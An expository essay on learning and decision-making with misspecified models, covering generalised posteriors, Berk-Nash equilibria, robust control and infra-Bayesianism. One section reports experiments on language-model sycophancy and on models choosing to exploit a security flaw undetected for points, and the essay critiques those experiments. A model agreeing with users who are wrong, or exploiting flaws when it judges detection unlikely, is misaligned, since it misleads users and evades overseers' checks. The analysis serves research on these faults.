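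An agent can use this to make its learning match its own measure of closeness to the truth. After 655 heads in 1,000 tosses of the coin with a true chance of heads of 0.655, Bayes' rule favours 0.5 over 0.8 by about 3,900 to 1, even though 0.8 is nearer the true chance. With the loss (θ − x)², where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the total loss is 250 for 0.5 and 247 for 0.8, so the odds favour 0.8 by e³, or about 20 to 1.

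A suitable loss can also limit the influence of outliers. Under Bayes' rule, the loss grows without limit as an observation's probability approaches zero, so a single outlier can dominate the estimate. If 99 temperature readings are 20 degrees and a faulty one is 1,020, an agent with a normal model and a weak prior will estimate about 30 degrees, the mean. With the loss |θ − x|, it will estimate the median, which is 20.

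The agent also does not need to model everything in its data. Bissiri and colleagues looked for genetic markers related to survival in 918 colon cancer patients. Their loss function compared the patients' risks with one another, so they did not have to model how the underlying risk of death changes over time.

This freedom makes the scale of the loss arbitrary. Doubling the squared loss would leave 0.8 ahead but change the odds from 20:1 to about 400:1. Likelihoods have no such ambiguity because probabilities must add up to 1. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore requires calibrating the loss against the prior, so that the agent would be willing to bet at the resulting odds. Bissiri and colleagues list several ways to choose w without recommending one. For instance, the agent can decide how many observations its prior is worth, or match its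 intervals to those that would cover the target in repeated studies.

### Scoring the average prediction

In all these methods the agent scores each hypothesis separately and usually ends up with only one. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose scoring the prediction that the agent gets by averaging over its hypotheses. One can write the ordinary posterior as the distribution Q over hypotheses that minimises

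−(1/n) Σ [average of log p_θ(xᵢ) under Q] + KL(Q, π)/n.

The predictively oriented posterior minimises

−(1/n) Σ log [average of p_θ(xᵢ) under Q] + KL(Q, π)/n.

The only difference is that the agent now averages before taking the logarithm. For the coin with a true chance of 0.6, let q be the weight on 0.8, leaving 1 − q on 0.3. The ordinary score is a straight-line function of q, so its minimum is at one end and the agent eventually gives all its weight to 0.8. The new score depends on the averaged chance of heads, which is 0.3 + 0.5q, and after 60 heads in 100 tosses it is

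−0.6 ln(0.3 + 0.5q) − 0.4 ln(0.7 − 0.5q),

plus the small penalty for leaving the prior. Without the penalty, the minimum is where the averaged chance equals 0.6, which gives weights of 0.6 on 0.8 and 0.4 on 0.3. An equal prior moves q only to 0.596. The table compares this with the other methods after the same 100 tosses.

| Method | Weight on 0.8 | Predicted chance of heads | Weight on 0.8 in the long run |
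|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.9998 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Likelihood to the power 1/2 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Coarsened, with α = 50 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Squared loss, with w = 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Predictively oriented | 0.596 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

McLatchie and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that their method's predictions converge on the truth whenever some average of the models matches it. If no average is exactly right but averaging helps, the method eventually predicts better than Bayes' rule. If one of the models is true, it loses little by comparison. They also tested the method on the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The standard posterior's intervals were overconfident in the tails, and the new method's were much better calibrated.

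The agent has to apply the weights afresh to each toss, as if somebody picked one of two coins at random every time. If it treated the weights as credences about a fixed coin, it would calculate the probability of two heads in a row as 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.42, but the correct figure is 0.6² = 0.36.

It also gives up the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues require. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.6 that the chance of heads is 0.8 always raises that credence to 0.8 after seeing a head, whatever came before. The predictively oriented agent cannot compute its new weights from the old ones and the latest toss alone, so it has to keep its data and solve for the weights again after each toss. If it has seen six heads in ten tosses, another head raises its weight on 0.8 from 0.57 to 0.63, but after 60 heads in 100 the weight rises only from 0.596 to 0.604.

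An agent could often get similar predictions without this sacrifice by adding the averages to its hypothesis space and applying Bayes' rule to them. In this example, it would need a prior over the proportion of tosses that come from each of two imaginary coins. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) shows how close the two approaches are. With the logarithmic score, the paper's practical approximation is a tempered posterior for an equal mixture of several copies of the model. The 2025 paper argues against ordinary mixture models because they need priors for the number of components and their weights, and because their parameters are harder to interpret. This matters to a scientist who wants to interpret the parameters, but an agent that has to make consistent bets over time has more reason to choose the mixture.

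### What the credences mean

The agent that gives odds of 6,200 to 1 for 0.8 may know that the coin's chance is not 0.8. *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* (Sprenger, 2019) defends reading such odds hypothetically, as what the agent would believe if it supposed that one of its hypotheses was true.

On this reading, an agent cannot take its expectations about the real world directly from model-based probabilities. Sprenger compares the agent to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone and then corrects for air resistance by judgement. How to make such corrections in general remains an open question.

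Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, objects that "supposing" can mean two things. If humans are not responsible for global warming, something else must be, so we should expect signs of another cause, such as a large rise in the Sun's output. If humans had not been responsible, there would have been no warming and no such signs. Ordinary conditional probability uses the "if they are not" kind of supposition, which keeps everything else the agent knows, and a model known to be false would contradict that knowledge. The "if they had not been" kind avoids the contradiction, but only by describing what to believe in another possible world. Dethier doubts that this tells us how well evidence confirms hypotheses in our own.

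Niiniluoto (2021) finds Vassend's alternative, the probability of being closest to the truth, basically correct but in need of technical corrections. This reading can give very different numbers. Suppose the agent starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely to be the coin's true chance of heads. If KL divergence measures closeness, 0.8 is closer than 0.3 whenever the true chance is above 0.561. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the probability that 0.8 is closer is about 0.78, or odds of only 3.5 to 1.

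The 6,200 to 1 from Bayes' rule is the answer to Sprenger's question, which supposes that the chance is either 0.3 or 0.8. Under that supposition, 60 heads would be overwhelming evidence for 0.8. They are much weaker evidence that 0.8 is the better approximation, because a coin with a true chance of 0.55 could easily produce 60 heads, and 0.3 would approximate that chance better. Vassend allows that the new reading may justify a different updating rule, and the coin example suggests that it requires one.

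An agent can estimate the probability that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth without listing every other possible chance. The Bayesian bootstrap gives each observation a random weight, finds the hypothesis that best fits the weighted data, and repeats this many times. For this coin, 0.8 fits best about 79% of the time. Jewson cites work that chooses the power w to match bootstrap results. No fixed w works in this example, because matching the 3.5 to 1 odds takes a power of about 1/7 after 100 tosses and about 1/17 after 1,000.

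Bissiri and colleagues also want credences about which value is best, so they face Vassend's objection that such claims have no likelihood to put into Bayes' rule. They can reply that their rule treats the likelihood as a loss, and that the posterior solves a decision problem. The zero-probability puzzle then disappears, because the agent never claims that any hypothesis is true.

This makes the procedure consistent, but the resulting odds still aren't safe to bet on. Jewson points out that the posterior is valid only for someone who agrees that the formula measures what makes credences good, and that the posterior's uncertainty isn't guaranteed to mean anything. The bootstrap comparison is a useful check on the odds. An agent betting on which hypothesis is closest should not use odds of 6,200 to 1 when the 0.3 hypothesis would win a fifth of the comparisons.

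### New weights on old concepts

None of these methods can help an agent whose hypotheses all lack the concept it needs. For the coin that repeats its previous result, tempering can correct the interval around 0.5, and a different loss can change what the agent estimates. A predictively oriented posterior can average over every possible chance of heads. But these averages all ignore the last toss, so the agent keeps predicting even odds.

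Averages can also match the data for the wrong reason. McLatchie and colleagues applied their predictively oriented posterior to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, using a standard logistic curve for how the chance of success falls with distance. The standard Bayesian posterior concentrated on one curve, while theirs split between two, which they suggest may reflect two groups of golfers. The split is a useful warning that one logistic curve is not enough, but it does not show what is missing. In 2002 Andrew Gelman and Deborah Nolan had explained putting with a single group of golfers by modelling the angle of the shot. A putt aimed at the centre of the hole can be off by about 3 degrees from 2 feet away and still go in, but by only 0.3 degrees from 20 feet. An agent could not have got the idea of measuring that angle by reweighting logistic curves.

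## How acting on a false model can keep it in place

The convergence theorems for false models assume that the agent's actions do not affect its data, which is untrue of most agents. A shop, for example, sees how customers respond only to the prices it charges. If its model of demand is false, the price it chooses using that model may still produce data that fit the model.

### A price that supports a wrong demand curve

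Suppose a shop has no costs and sells an average of 15 − p units a day when the price is p dollars. Its best price is $7.50, which brings in $56.25 a day. The owner assumes that each extra dollar on the price loses her two sales a day, when it really loses her one, so she considers only demand curves of the form w − 2p. She estimates w from her sales and charges w/4, the price that would maximise revenue on the estimated curve. Economists have studied this kind of seller in several papers, including Dai, Chen and Qian's *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026).

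On a day with price p she sells about 15 − p units, which fits her formula if w = 15 + p. Over many days, her best estimate of w is 15 plus the average price she has charged. If she starts at $7, she estimates w at 22 and cuts the price to $5.50. The cut lowers the average, so she lowers her estimate and cuts the price again, and over time the price approaches $5. At that price she sells 10 units, as the curve 20 − 2p predicts, and $5 is the best price on that curve. She earns $50 a day and her forecasts are right on average. She would earn more at $7.50, but she expects that price to bring in only $37.50.

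Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define this kind of resting point. To check whether a strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, one first works out how often it uses each action x, written σ(x), and what outcomes each action really produces. One then measures how badly each model θ in the agent's hypothesis space fits those outcomes, giving more weight to the actions the agent uses more often:

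K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × D(true outcomes of x, outcomes of x according to θ),

where D is the KL divergence. The agent may believe any of the models with the smallest K, or divide its credence among them. The strategy is an equilibrium if some such belief makes every action it uses optimal.

If the noise in the owner's sales is normal with variance 1, charging p every day gives K = (15 + p − w)²/2, so the best-fitting value of w is 15 + p. At $5 that value is 20, which makes $5 the optimal price under the owner's model, so $5 is an equilibrium. A price of $6 is not an equilibrium, because the best-fitting value is then 21 and the optimal price under the model is $5.25.

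In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's beliefs only have to fit the outcomes as well as its hypotheses allow, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they must be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, under mild conditions on the models. They also prove that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

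### What more data can repair

Another ten years of sales at $5 would only make the owner more certain that w is 20. Whether trying other prices would help depends on what her hypothesis space contains.

Suppose a second owner considers any slope possible. At $5, the false curve 20 − 2p and the true curve 15 − p both predict 10 sales, so she too may believe the false one and stay at $5. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent is right about the results of what it does but may be wrong about everything else. She would discover her mistake if she tried another price for a few weeks, because only the true curve fits the sales at both prices.

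The first owner would learn nothing useful from the same experiment. If she charges $3 and $7 on alternate days, the average price is still $5, so she still estimates w at 20 and still thinks $5 is best. She sells 12 units at $3, where she expected 14, and 8 units at $7, where she expected 6. A flatter curve would explain both errors, but her hypothesis space doesn't include one.

Esponda and Pouzo give another example, in which the agent keeps seeing the results of both its options. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback, which rules out regression to the mean. Poor performances tend to be followed by better ones, so criticism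 appears to work. Praise appears to do harm because good performances tend to be followed by worse ones.

The instructor also loses reputation for criticising a good performance or praising a bad one, in proportion to how good or bad it was. If this loss is about 1.8 per standard deviation, then in equilibrium the instructor praises only performances more than one standard deviation above average, which are the best 16%. The instructor then believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.29 and that praise lowers it by 1.53. Observing more students would not change these beliefs, but adding a parameter to the instructor's model for how far the first performance predicts the second would, because the instructor would learn that this parameter and both effects are zero.

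A false model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who wrongly thinks that the tax rate on an extra dollar is the same at every income. His decision about how much to work depends on the average rate on an extra dollar over the range in which he earns. If he estimates that rate by fitting a straight line to his income and taxes, he gets it right and works the optimal amount, even though he is wrong about the tax schedule. If he instead assumes that the rate on an extra dollar equals his total tax divided by his income, he underestimates it under a progressive tax and works too much.

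When several explanations fit the data equally well, more data can make an agent confident of one without showing that it is true. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) describes a worker whose poor results could mean that she has no ability, whatever her circumstances, or that she has some ability and bad circumstances exactly cancel it. She comes to blame her ability, with odds that grow roughly as the square root of the number of observations, because far more parameter values almost fit the data near zero ability than near the exact cancellation. She does so even if the second explanation is true, although her smooth prior gives such an exact coincidence a probability of zero.

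False models can also survive competition. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that people with a false model can earn more than people with a correct one when they play games against each other. For example, someone who thinks that only their own choices matter may in effect commit to a strategy, and better-informed opponents then adapt to it.

### When behaviour never settles

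In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko described a seller with a false demand model whose prices cycle forever. Esponda and Pouzo work through a version with two prices. On average, the seller sells 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10. She considers only demand curves of the form a − bp, where p is the price, a is between 33 and 40, and b is between 3 and 3.5. These limits exclude the line through both points, 42 − 4p. If she always charges $10, the curves that fit her sales predict 27 to 30 sales at $2, so $2 looks better. If she always charges $2, the best-fitting curve is 40 − 3p, which predicts 10 sales at $10. That would bring in $100 instead of $68, so she switches back.

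The seller can't settle on either price alone, because the only Berk-Nash equilibrium is to charge $2 with probability 35/36 and $10 with probability 1/36. The best-fitting demand curve is then 40 − (10/3)p, on which both prices bring in about $67.

Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, offer a weaker prediction that holds whether or not behaviour settles. They look for the largest set of actions in which each action is optimal under some belief that best fits data generated within the set. Any action a learner takes infinitely often belongs to this set, and one can find the set by elimination. For the first shop owner, prices from $0 to $15 lead to estimates of w between 15 and 30, and only prices from $3.75 to $7.50 are optimal under those estimates. Repeating the step narrows the range to $4.69 to $5.63, and further repetition shrinks it towards $5. Her price must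 therefore converge to $5. For the seller who chooses between $2 and $10, elimination removes neither price.

Built-in experimentation does not rule out cycles. Under Thompson sampling, a common method in online learning, the agent draws one model at random from its posterior each period and acts as if that model were true. Dai and colleagues classify all the possible long-run outcomes for such an agent with two models and two actions. If both models recommend the same action, the agent always takes it. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which model better fits the data each action produces.

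The table applies this classification to three shop owners who each consider two demand curves. The bracketed numbers are the sales that the higher and lower curves predict.

| True demand | Curves considered and their best prices | Sales at the lower price | Sales at the higher price | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 − p | 24 − 2p ($6), 16 − 2p ($4) | 11 (16, 8) | 9 (12, 4) | Settles on $6 or $4 |
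| 13 − p | 24 − 2p ($6), 16 − 2p ($4) | 9 (16, 8) | 7 (12, 4) | Settles on $4 |
| 30 − 2p | 24 − p ($12), 16 − p ($8) | 14 (16, 8) | 6 (12, 4) | Never settles |

In the first row, each curve fits better at the price the owner would set if she believed it, so whichever curve she considers more likely early on tends to stay that way. If she starts with even odds on the two curves, she is equally likely to end up earning $54 a day or $44.

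In the second row, the lower curve fits better at both prices, so she always ends up charging $4. That brings in $36 a day, while $6 would bring in $42. Dai and colleagues list a long-run loss of zero for this kind of case, but the loss is zero only if the better-fitting model also recommends the better action.

In the third row, each curve fits her sales worse than the other does at the price that would be best if it were true. When the owner leans towards the higher curve, she charges $12 and sells less than it predicts, which pushes her towards the lower one. She then charges $8 and sells more than that curve predicts, which pushes her back. This cycle continues however much data she collects. In the long run she spends half her time at each price and averages $92 a day, when she could earn $112 by staying at $8. With a larger hypothesis space that included every value of the intercept,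 she would settle permanently at $10 if she always charged the best price on her estimated curve. She would then earn $100 a day, which is better than cycling but still $12 less than she could earn at $8.

### Sycophancy as an equilibrium

Language models can also act on false evidence they have generated themselves. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a text adventure in which one language model chose the actions and another simulated the game. When the first model tried to dance, the simulator reported that dancing was impossible there and that the score had gone up by ten points. The first model concluded that silly actions earn points and tried singing next.

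Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use Berk-Nash rationalizability to explain lasting faults in language models in *Epistemic Traps*. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They model reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers tune a language model towards replies that people prefer or that a reward model trained on people's judgments scores highly. The action is the reply, the outcome is its rating, the true process is the raters or the reward model, and the hypothesis space is the language model's assumptions about what earns good ratings.

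The agent can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Agreeing really earns a good rating with probability p_S and correcting with probability p_H. The agent assumes that if agreeing succeeds with probability θ, correcting must succeed with probability 1 − θ. It can't represent a world in which raters like both replies, or neither. If it agrees in a share s of its replies, the best-fitting value is

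θ* = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H),

and it prefers to agree when θ* is above 0.5.

Suppose agreeing earns a good rating 60% of the time (p_S = 0.6) and correcting earns one 90% of the time (p_H = 0.9). An agent that always agrees finds that θ* is 0.6, infers that correcting would succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects finds that θ* is 0.1, infers that agreeing would succeed only 10% of the time, and keeps correcting. Both behaviours are equilibria, even though correcting earns good ratings more often. If p_S is 0.2 and p_H is 0.4, whichever reply the agent gives fails more than half the time, so it concludes that the other must be better and keeps switching. Correcting is the only rationalizable behaviour when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it, whereas an agent with a correctly specified model would correct whenever p_H exceeds p_S. Xu and colleagues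 get the same results for hallucination by replacing "agree" and "correct" with "fluent but false" and "true".

The experimenters tested these predictions on six models released in 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The prompt told each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to check the history to see what had earned rewards. A user then stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose AGREE or CORRECT. The experimenters varied p_S and p_H over a 10 × 10 grid and ran 50 rounds at each point, with 10 repetitions. The models saw only the last ten rounds.

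The results match the theory. In the final ten rounds, the models almost never agreed when p_S was low and p_H was high, and nearly always agreed when p_S was high and p_H was low. Results varied widely between runs when both were high, and the models switched between replies most often when both were low.

A second experiment concerned deception. Each round, a model could report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it, which earned 100 points if it went undetected and cost 100 if it did not. Exploiting is worthwhile if the probability of detection is below

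(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45.

Xu and colleagues varied the true probability of detection from 0% to 100% and gave the models three different prompts. In the first, the model was described as "structurally OPTIMISTIC", with an estimate of the risk below 10% that it rarely updated, even after failures. In the second, it was described as pessimistic, with an estimate above 90% and safety as its highest priority. In the third, it was instructed to estimate the risk from the observed frequency of detection, but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. The optimistic models exploited the flaw almost every time, even when detection was certain, while the pessimistic ones almost never did, even when detection was impossible. With the third prompt, exploitation fell as the risk rose but often continued when the risk was above 45%.

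### What the experiments leave open

The sycophancy results don't show that the models hold the false belief described in the theory. Xu and colleagues assume that training has taught the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement, but they do not measure this. A simple rule that involves no beliefs about raters, repeating a reply after a reward and switching after a failure, would also produce the most switching when both probabilities are low. It would switch in about 69% of rounds with p_S = 0.2 and p_H = 0.4, but in only 20% with both at 0.8.

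Short memory could have a similar effect on a correctly specified agent. If the last ten rounds contain five attempts at each reply, and the true probabilities are 0.2 for agreeing and 0.4 for correcting, there is a 36% chance that agreeing will look at least as good as correcting. The theorems describe an agent whose data accumulate without limit, so an agent that remembers only the last ten rounds is a poor test of them.

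It is a further step from behaviour in a prompt to behaviour that comes from training. Xu and colleagues justify it by citing work that interprets learning from examples in a prompt as approximate Bayesian inference. But their models' weights never changed during the experiments, whereas reinforcement learning changes the weights and need not involve any estimate of θ. A basic policy-gradient method moves a model towards agreeing in proportion to

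s(1 − s)(p_S − p_H).

The direction of the change depends only on which reply earns more, so s = 0.5 has no special role. Training could still stall when a model almost always agrees, because the change at s = 0.99 is about 25 times smaller than at s = 0.5. The stall would then come from too little experimentation, which more training could overcome.

An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts by training several copies of a model with p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.9, starting from different rates of agreement. Under Xu and colleagues' theory, copies that start above 80% agreement would move towards always agreeing, whereas under the policy-gradient rule every copy would move towards correcting.

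The deception experiment is weaker evidence, because two of the three prompts largely determined the result. If a model keeps exploiting the flaw after being told to expect little risk and to disregard failures, we learn that it can follow instructions, but little about any beliefs that training might have fixed in its weights.

Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the agent's priors and not on the size of rewards, but they never varied the payoffs in the deception experiment, and their own formula contradicts the conclusion. An agent whose model excludes risks above 10% exploits the flaw because 10% is below the threshold of 45%. Raising the penalty from 100 points to more than 800 would bring the threshold below 10%. If the true risk were at least 10%, the agent's best-fitting belief would be 10%, and exploiting would no longer be an equilibrium. Similarly, an agent whose model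 excludes risks below 90% would stop being reliably honest if the prize rose above 1,000 points, because the threshold would exceed 90%.

The theorem does support the narrower claim that, with fixed payoffs and a true risk above the threshold, making detection even more likely does not change which behaviours can persist. An agent that cannot represent the higher risk will not respond to it, so improving detection alone will not deter such an agent.

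### What suspicion would have to change

None of these agents suspects its model. The owner who settled on $4 in the first row of the table sells 11 units a day, while her favoured curve predicts 8. If her daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 1, her average over 100 days will be about 30 standard errors above the prediction. Updating by Bayes' rule will not make her doubt the curve, because the rule only compares it with her other curve, which predicts 16. To become suspicious, she would have to check the favoured curve directly against her sales and treat a lasting gap as evidence that both curves are wrong. The same check would give the instructor and the owner whose prices cycle reason to doubt their models.

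An agent's suspicion that its model is wrong can also make its behaviour unstable. Jin cites work by Giacomo Lanzani (2025) in which an agent's concern about misspecification changes with experience, and this concern makes its behaviour cycle.

Checking her forecasts would not help the owner who charges $5, because they are right. She would have to doubt her assumption about the slope without any sign of trouble, and sometimes charge a price that is worse according to her model. At $6, for example, she expects 8 sales but would actually make 9, so she predicts that the experiment will lose her $2 a day when it would earn her an extra $4. If she doubts the model, she also needs a way to decide whether to experiment that does not rely on its estimate of the loss.

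## Choosing actions when no available model is trusted

An agent that distrusts its model still has to choose, and usually it has no other source of probabilities. It can keep the model but ask how badly each action would turn out if the model were somewhat wrong. It can also rely only on weaker claims that are more likely to be true, or prefer actions it can reverse once it understands more.

### Penalising distance from the model

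The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control from engineering into macroeconomics, beginning with a paper in 2001. The agent imagines an opponent who replaces the model's probabilities, q, with other probabilities, p, to make an action turn out badly. The opponent pays a penalty for moving away from the model. The value of the action is

min over p of [average of u under p + KL(p, q)/λ],

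where u is the payoff and λ is the agent's level of concern. When λ is close to 0, the penalty is so high that the opponent leaves the model alone, and the action is worth its ordinary expected value. When λ is very large, the opponent can change the probabilities almost freely, and the value approaches the worst payoff that the model considers possible.

*Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) gives the opponent's best choice as part of a more general result. The opponent multiplies the model's probability of each outcome by e^(−λu), where u is the payoff, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives more weight to low payoffs. The value of the action is −(1/λ) times the logarithm of the average of e^(−λu) under the model.

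For example, an agent can take a sure 8 or a bet that pays 10 with a modelled probability of 0.9 and otherwise pays nothing.

| Concern (λ) | Worst-case chance of winning | Value of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.0 | Bet |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 8.4 | Bet |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 7.5 | Sure 8 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 2.3 | Sure 8 |

The choice changes at a concern of about 0.15. This threshold depends on the size of the payoffs, so it means little by itself. If the agent could win 20 or take a sure 16, a concern of 0.1 would be enough for it to refuse the bet.

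An agent with several models also has to combine them. Average robust control calculates the value separately for each model and weights the results by the agent's credences π(q):

V(a) = Σ π(q) × min over p of [average of u(a) under p + KL(p, q)/λ].

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 in the model above and 0.1 in a model that gives the bet a 0.7 chance of winning. At a concern of 0.1, the bet is worth 8.4 under the first model and 5.8 under the second. The average weighted by credence is about 8.2, so the agent still bets.

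Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a more cautious criterion, which values each action using only the model that gives it the lowest value. Their agent would value the bet at 5.8 and take the sure 8. They reason that an agent can confidently rank one action above another only if the first has the higher robust value under every model. Many pairs fail this test, but the agent still has to choose, so they use caution to settle those cases. They also extend their analysis to less cautious criteria, including Bayesian ones.

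### Concern that depends on the evidence

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes the level of concern depend on how well the agent's models have explained the past. The agent updates its credences in the models by Bayes' rule, and after t observations sets

λ = LLR / (c × t).

LLR, the log-likelihood ratio, measures how much better the best unrestricted distribution fits the data than the agent's best model does, and c is a positive constant. Dividing LLR by t gives the average misfit per observation. This average and the concern both shrink to zero if one of the models is true. If all the models are false, the average approaches the KL divergence of the best-fitting one.

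Lanzani illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. On each toss, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. The agent considers only two hypotheses: the chance of heads is 0.9, or it is 0.4. The 0.4 hypothesis fits the tosses better, so an ordinary Bayesian becomes almost certain of it, bets on tails forever and loses 0.2 per toss on average.

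The average misfit of the 0.4 hypothesis is about 0.081. Under that hypothesis, a bet on tails has a negative robust value once λ exceeds 0.405. An agent that follows Lanzani's rule with c below 0.2 therefore eventually stops betting. It never learns the true chance of heads, but it notices that its best hypothesis predicts badly.

Lanzani calls an agent that uses this rule statistically sophisticated, and compares it with agents that react less or more strongly to misfit:

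- A lenient agent lets its concern fall towards zero even though the average misfit does not. If its behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, just like an agent with no concern at all. In the example, it bets on tails.
- A demanding agent lets its concern grow without limit whenever its models are false, for instance by dividing LLR by √t instead of t. If its behaviour settles, it chooses by the worst case among all the processes that its models do not rule out. Such an agent will eventually abandon even a very good model. If its only hypothesis is that the chance of heads is 0.59, it will stop betting on heads after about three million tosses, although the bet really earns 0.2 per toss.

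Two properties distinguish the statistically sophisticated agent: safety and consistency. An agent is safe if its long-run average payoff is at least close to what it could guarantee whatever the outcomes, which is zero in the coin example. Ordinary expected-value maximisation isn't safe. An agent is consistent if it does almost as well as possible when one of its models is true or very nearly true, which rules out always planning for the worst case. Lanzani proves that the rule has both properties for a suitable c, and that in some problems every rule that is always more lenient or always more demanding lacks at least one of them.

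The right c varies with the problem. An agent watching the coin would need to know the true chance of heads to work out that c must be below 0.2. It could choose a very small c to be safer, but then it would refuse good bets because of trivial errors in its models. The theorem also requires one model to fit best whatever the agent does. That condition fails for the shop owner who fixes the slope of her demand curve, because her best estimate of the intercept changes with her price.

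When that owner charges $5, her forecasts are correct, so under Lanzani's rule her concern falls to zero and she stays where she is. A fixed level of concern would make her do slightly worse. Random variation in sales has a larger effect on revenue at higher prices, so at price p her revenue has a robust value of

p(w − 2p) − λp²/2.

With λ = 0.1, her price would settle at $4.84, even further from the best price of $7.50. Robust control makes her avoid exposure to her model's errors, but she needs to charge a different price to discover them.

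### Policy cycles and tax bills

If an agent's concern depends on how well its model fits, its behaviour can cycle. Suppose the bet that pays 10 wins with probability 0.7, while the agent's only model says 0.9, and c is 0.5. The agent starts by betting and loses more often than its model predicts, so its concern rises above 0.15 and it switches to the sure 8. The model predicts that payoff correctly, so the average misfit falls until the agent bets again. In the long run it bets about half the time and averages 7.5 per round, less than the 8 it would get by never betting. With c at 0.05, it would bet only 5% of the time and average 7.95.

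Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain why central banks alternate between cautious and aggressive monetary policy. In his model, a bank can raise inflation to reduce unemployment, but it doesn't realise that the aggressive policy also makes inflation more variable. The bank's model explains the results of the cautious policy well, so its concern about misspecification falls and it becomes aggressive. Its model then fits the results badly, so its concern rises and it becomes cautious again. If c is small enough, neither policy can last. This fits the historical cycles that Sargent and others have described, but Lanzani does not estimate the model from data. He also holds the bank's main beliefs fixed to isolate the effect of concern. Changing beliefs can also cause cycles, as with the seller who switches between $2 and $10.

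Fudenberg and Mudekereza show that an agent can escape such cycles if it also prefers simple worst cases. They also penalise the opponent for spreading probability over many outcomes. In their model of a choice between a safe and a risky action, a strong enough preference for simplicity ends the cycling. This preference usually favours the safe action. They apply the model to a central bank that keeps switching between a fixed exchange rate and a managed one, and argue that stability can make the economy better off.

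That result depends on how the agent describes outcomes that make no difference to it. In the main example, the safe action has two equally likely outcomes with the same payoff. If one of them were almost certain, the same preference for simplicity would favour the risky action, even though the safe payoff would be unchanged.

Lanzani also offers evidence from taxpayers. Some confuse their average tax rate with the rate on an extra dollar, the mistake that leads Esponda and Pouzo's worker to work too much. Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky found in 2020 that about 40% of the people they studied had beliefs that fit this mistake, but 20% fewer acted on it. Lanzani's explanation is that people lose confidence in their simple model when they receive tax bills that don't fit it, so they work less, which brings them closer to the right amount.

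The finding fits this explanation but does not test it, because people may fail to act on their beliefs for many other reasons. In Lanzani's formal version, the taxpayer's simple model can also match the average bill at the income they choose. The misfit arises only because the taxpayer misjudges how much bills vary.

Concern that a model is wrong can also make a mistake worse. Lanzani describes a buyer who does not realise that sellers ask more for better goods and so bids too little. Poor forecasts make the buyer more cautious, which pushes the bid even lower, towards the most cautious bid of zero.

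### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism starts from weaker hypotheses instead of correcting the predictions of detailed ones. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, building on the theory of imprecise probability. For each action, an ordinary hypothesis gives a single probability distribution over outcomes, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is always somewhere in the set, even if it changes from one round to the next.

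*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion without trusting any assumption about its driver. Physics and the car's design limit how fast the car can accelerate from rest, but they don't determine whether the driver will press the pedal. An agent can learn these limits without learning anything about drivers.

The agent values each action by its expected payoff under the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows. The value of a hypothesis, V, is the value of its best action. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure the agent's performance over T rounds by

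regret = T × V − expected total payoff,

where V is the value of a true hypothesis. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average payoff will eventually be at least about V, even if an adversary chooses from the set after studying the agent's past behaviour.

Suppose again that an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 8 and a bet that pays 10 if it wins. One of its hypotheses is that the chance of winning is always at least 0.85, and another is that it is always at least 0.7. If the chance varies between 0.86 and 0.95 for reasons the agent will never understand, both hypotheses are true. The stronger one guarantees an expected payoff of at least 8.5 per bet, so a successful learner will average at least about 8.5. If the chance sometimes falls to 0.75 and the agent wins well under 85% of its bets, it can reject the stronger hypothesis and take the sure 8.

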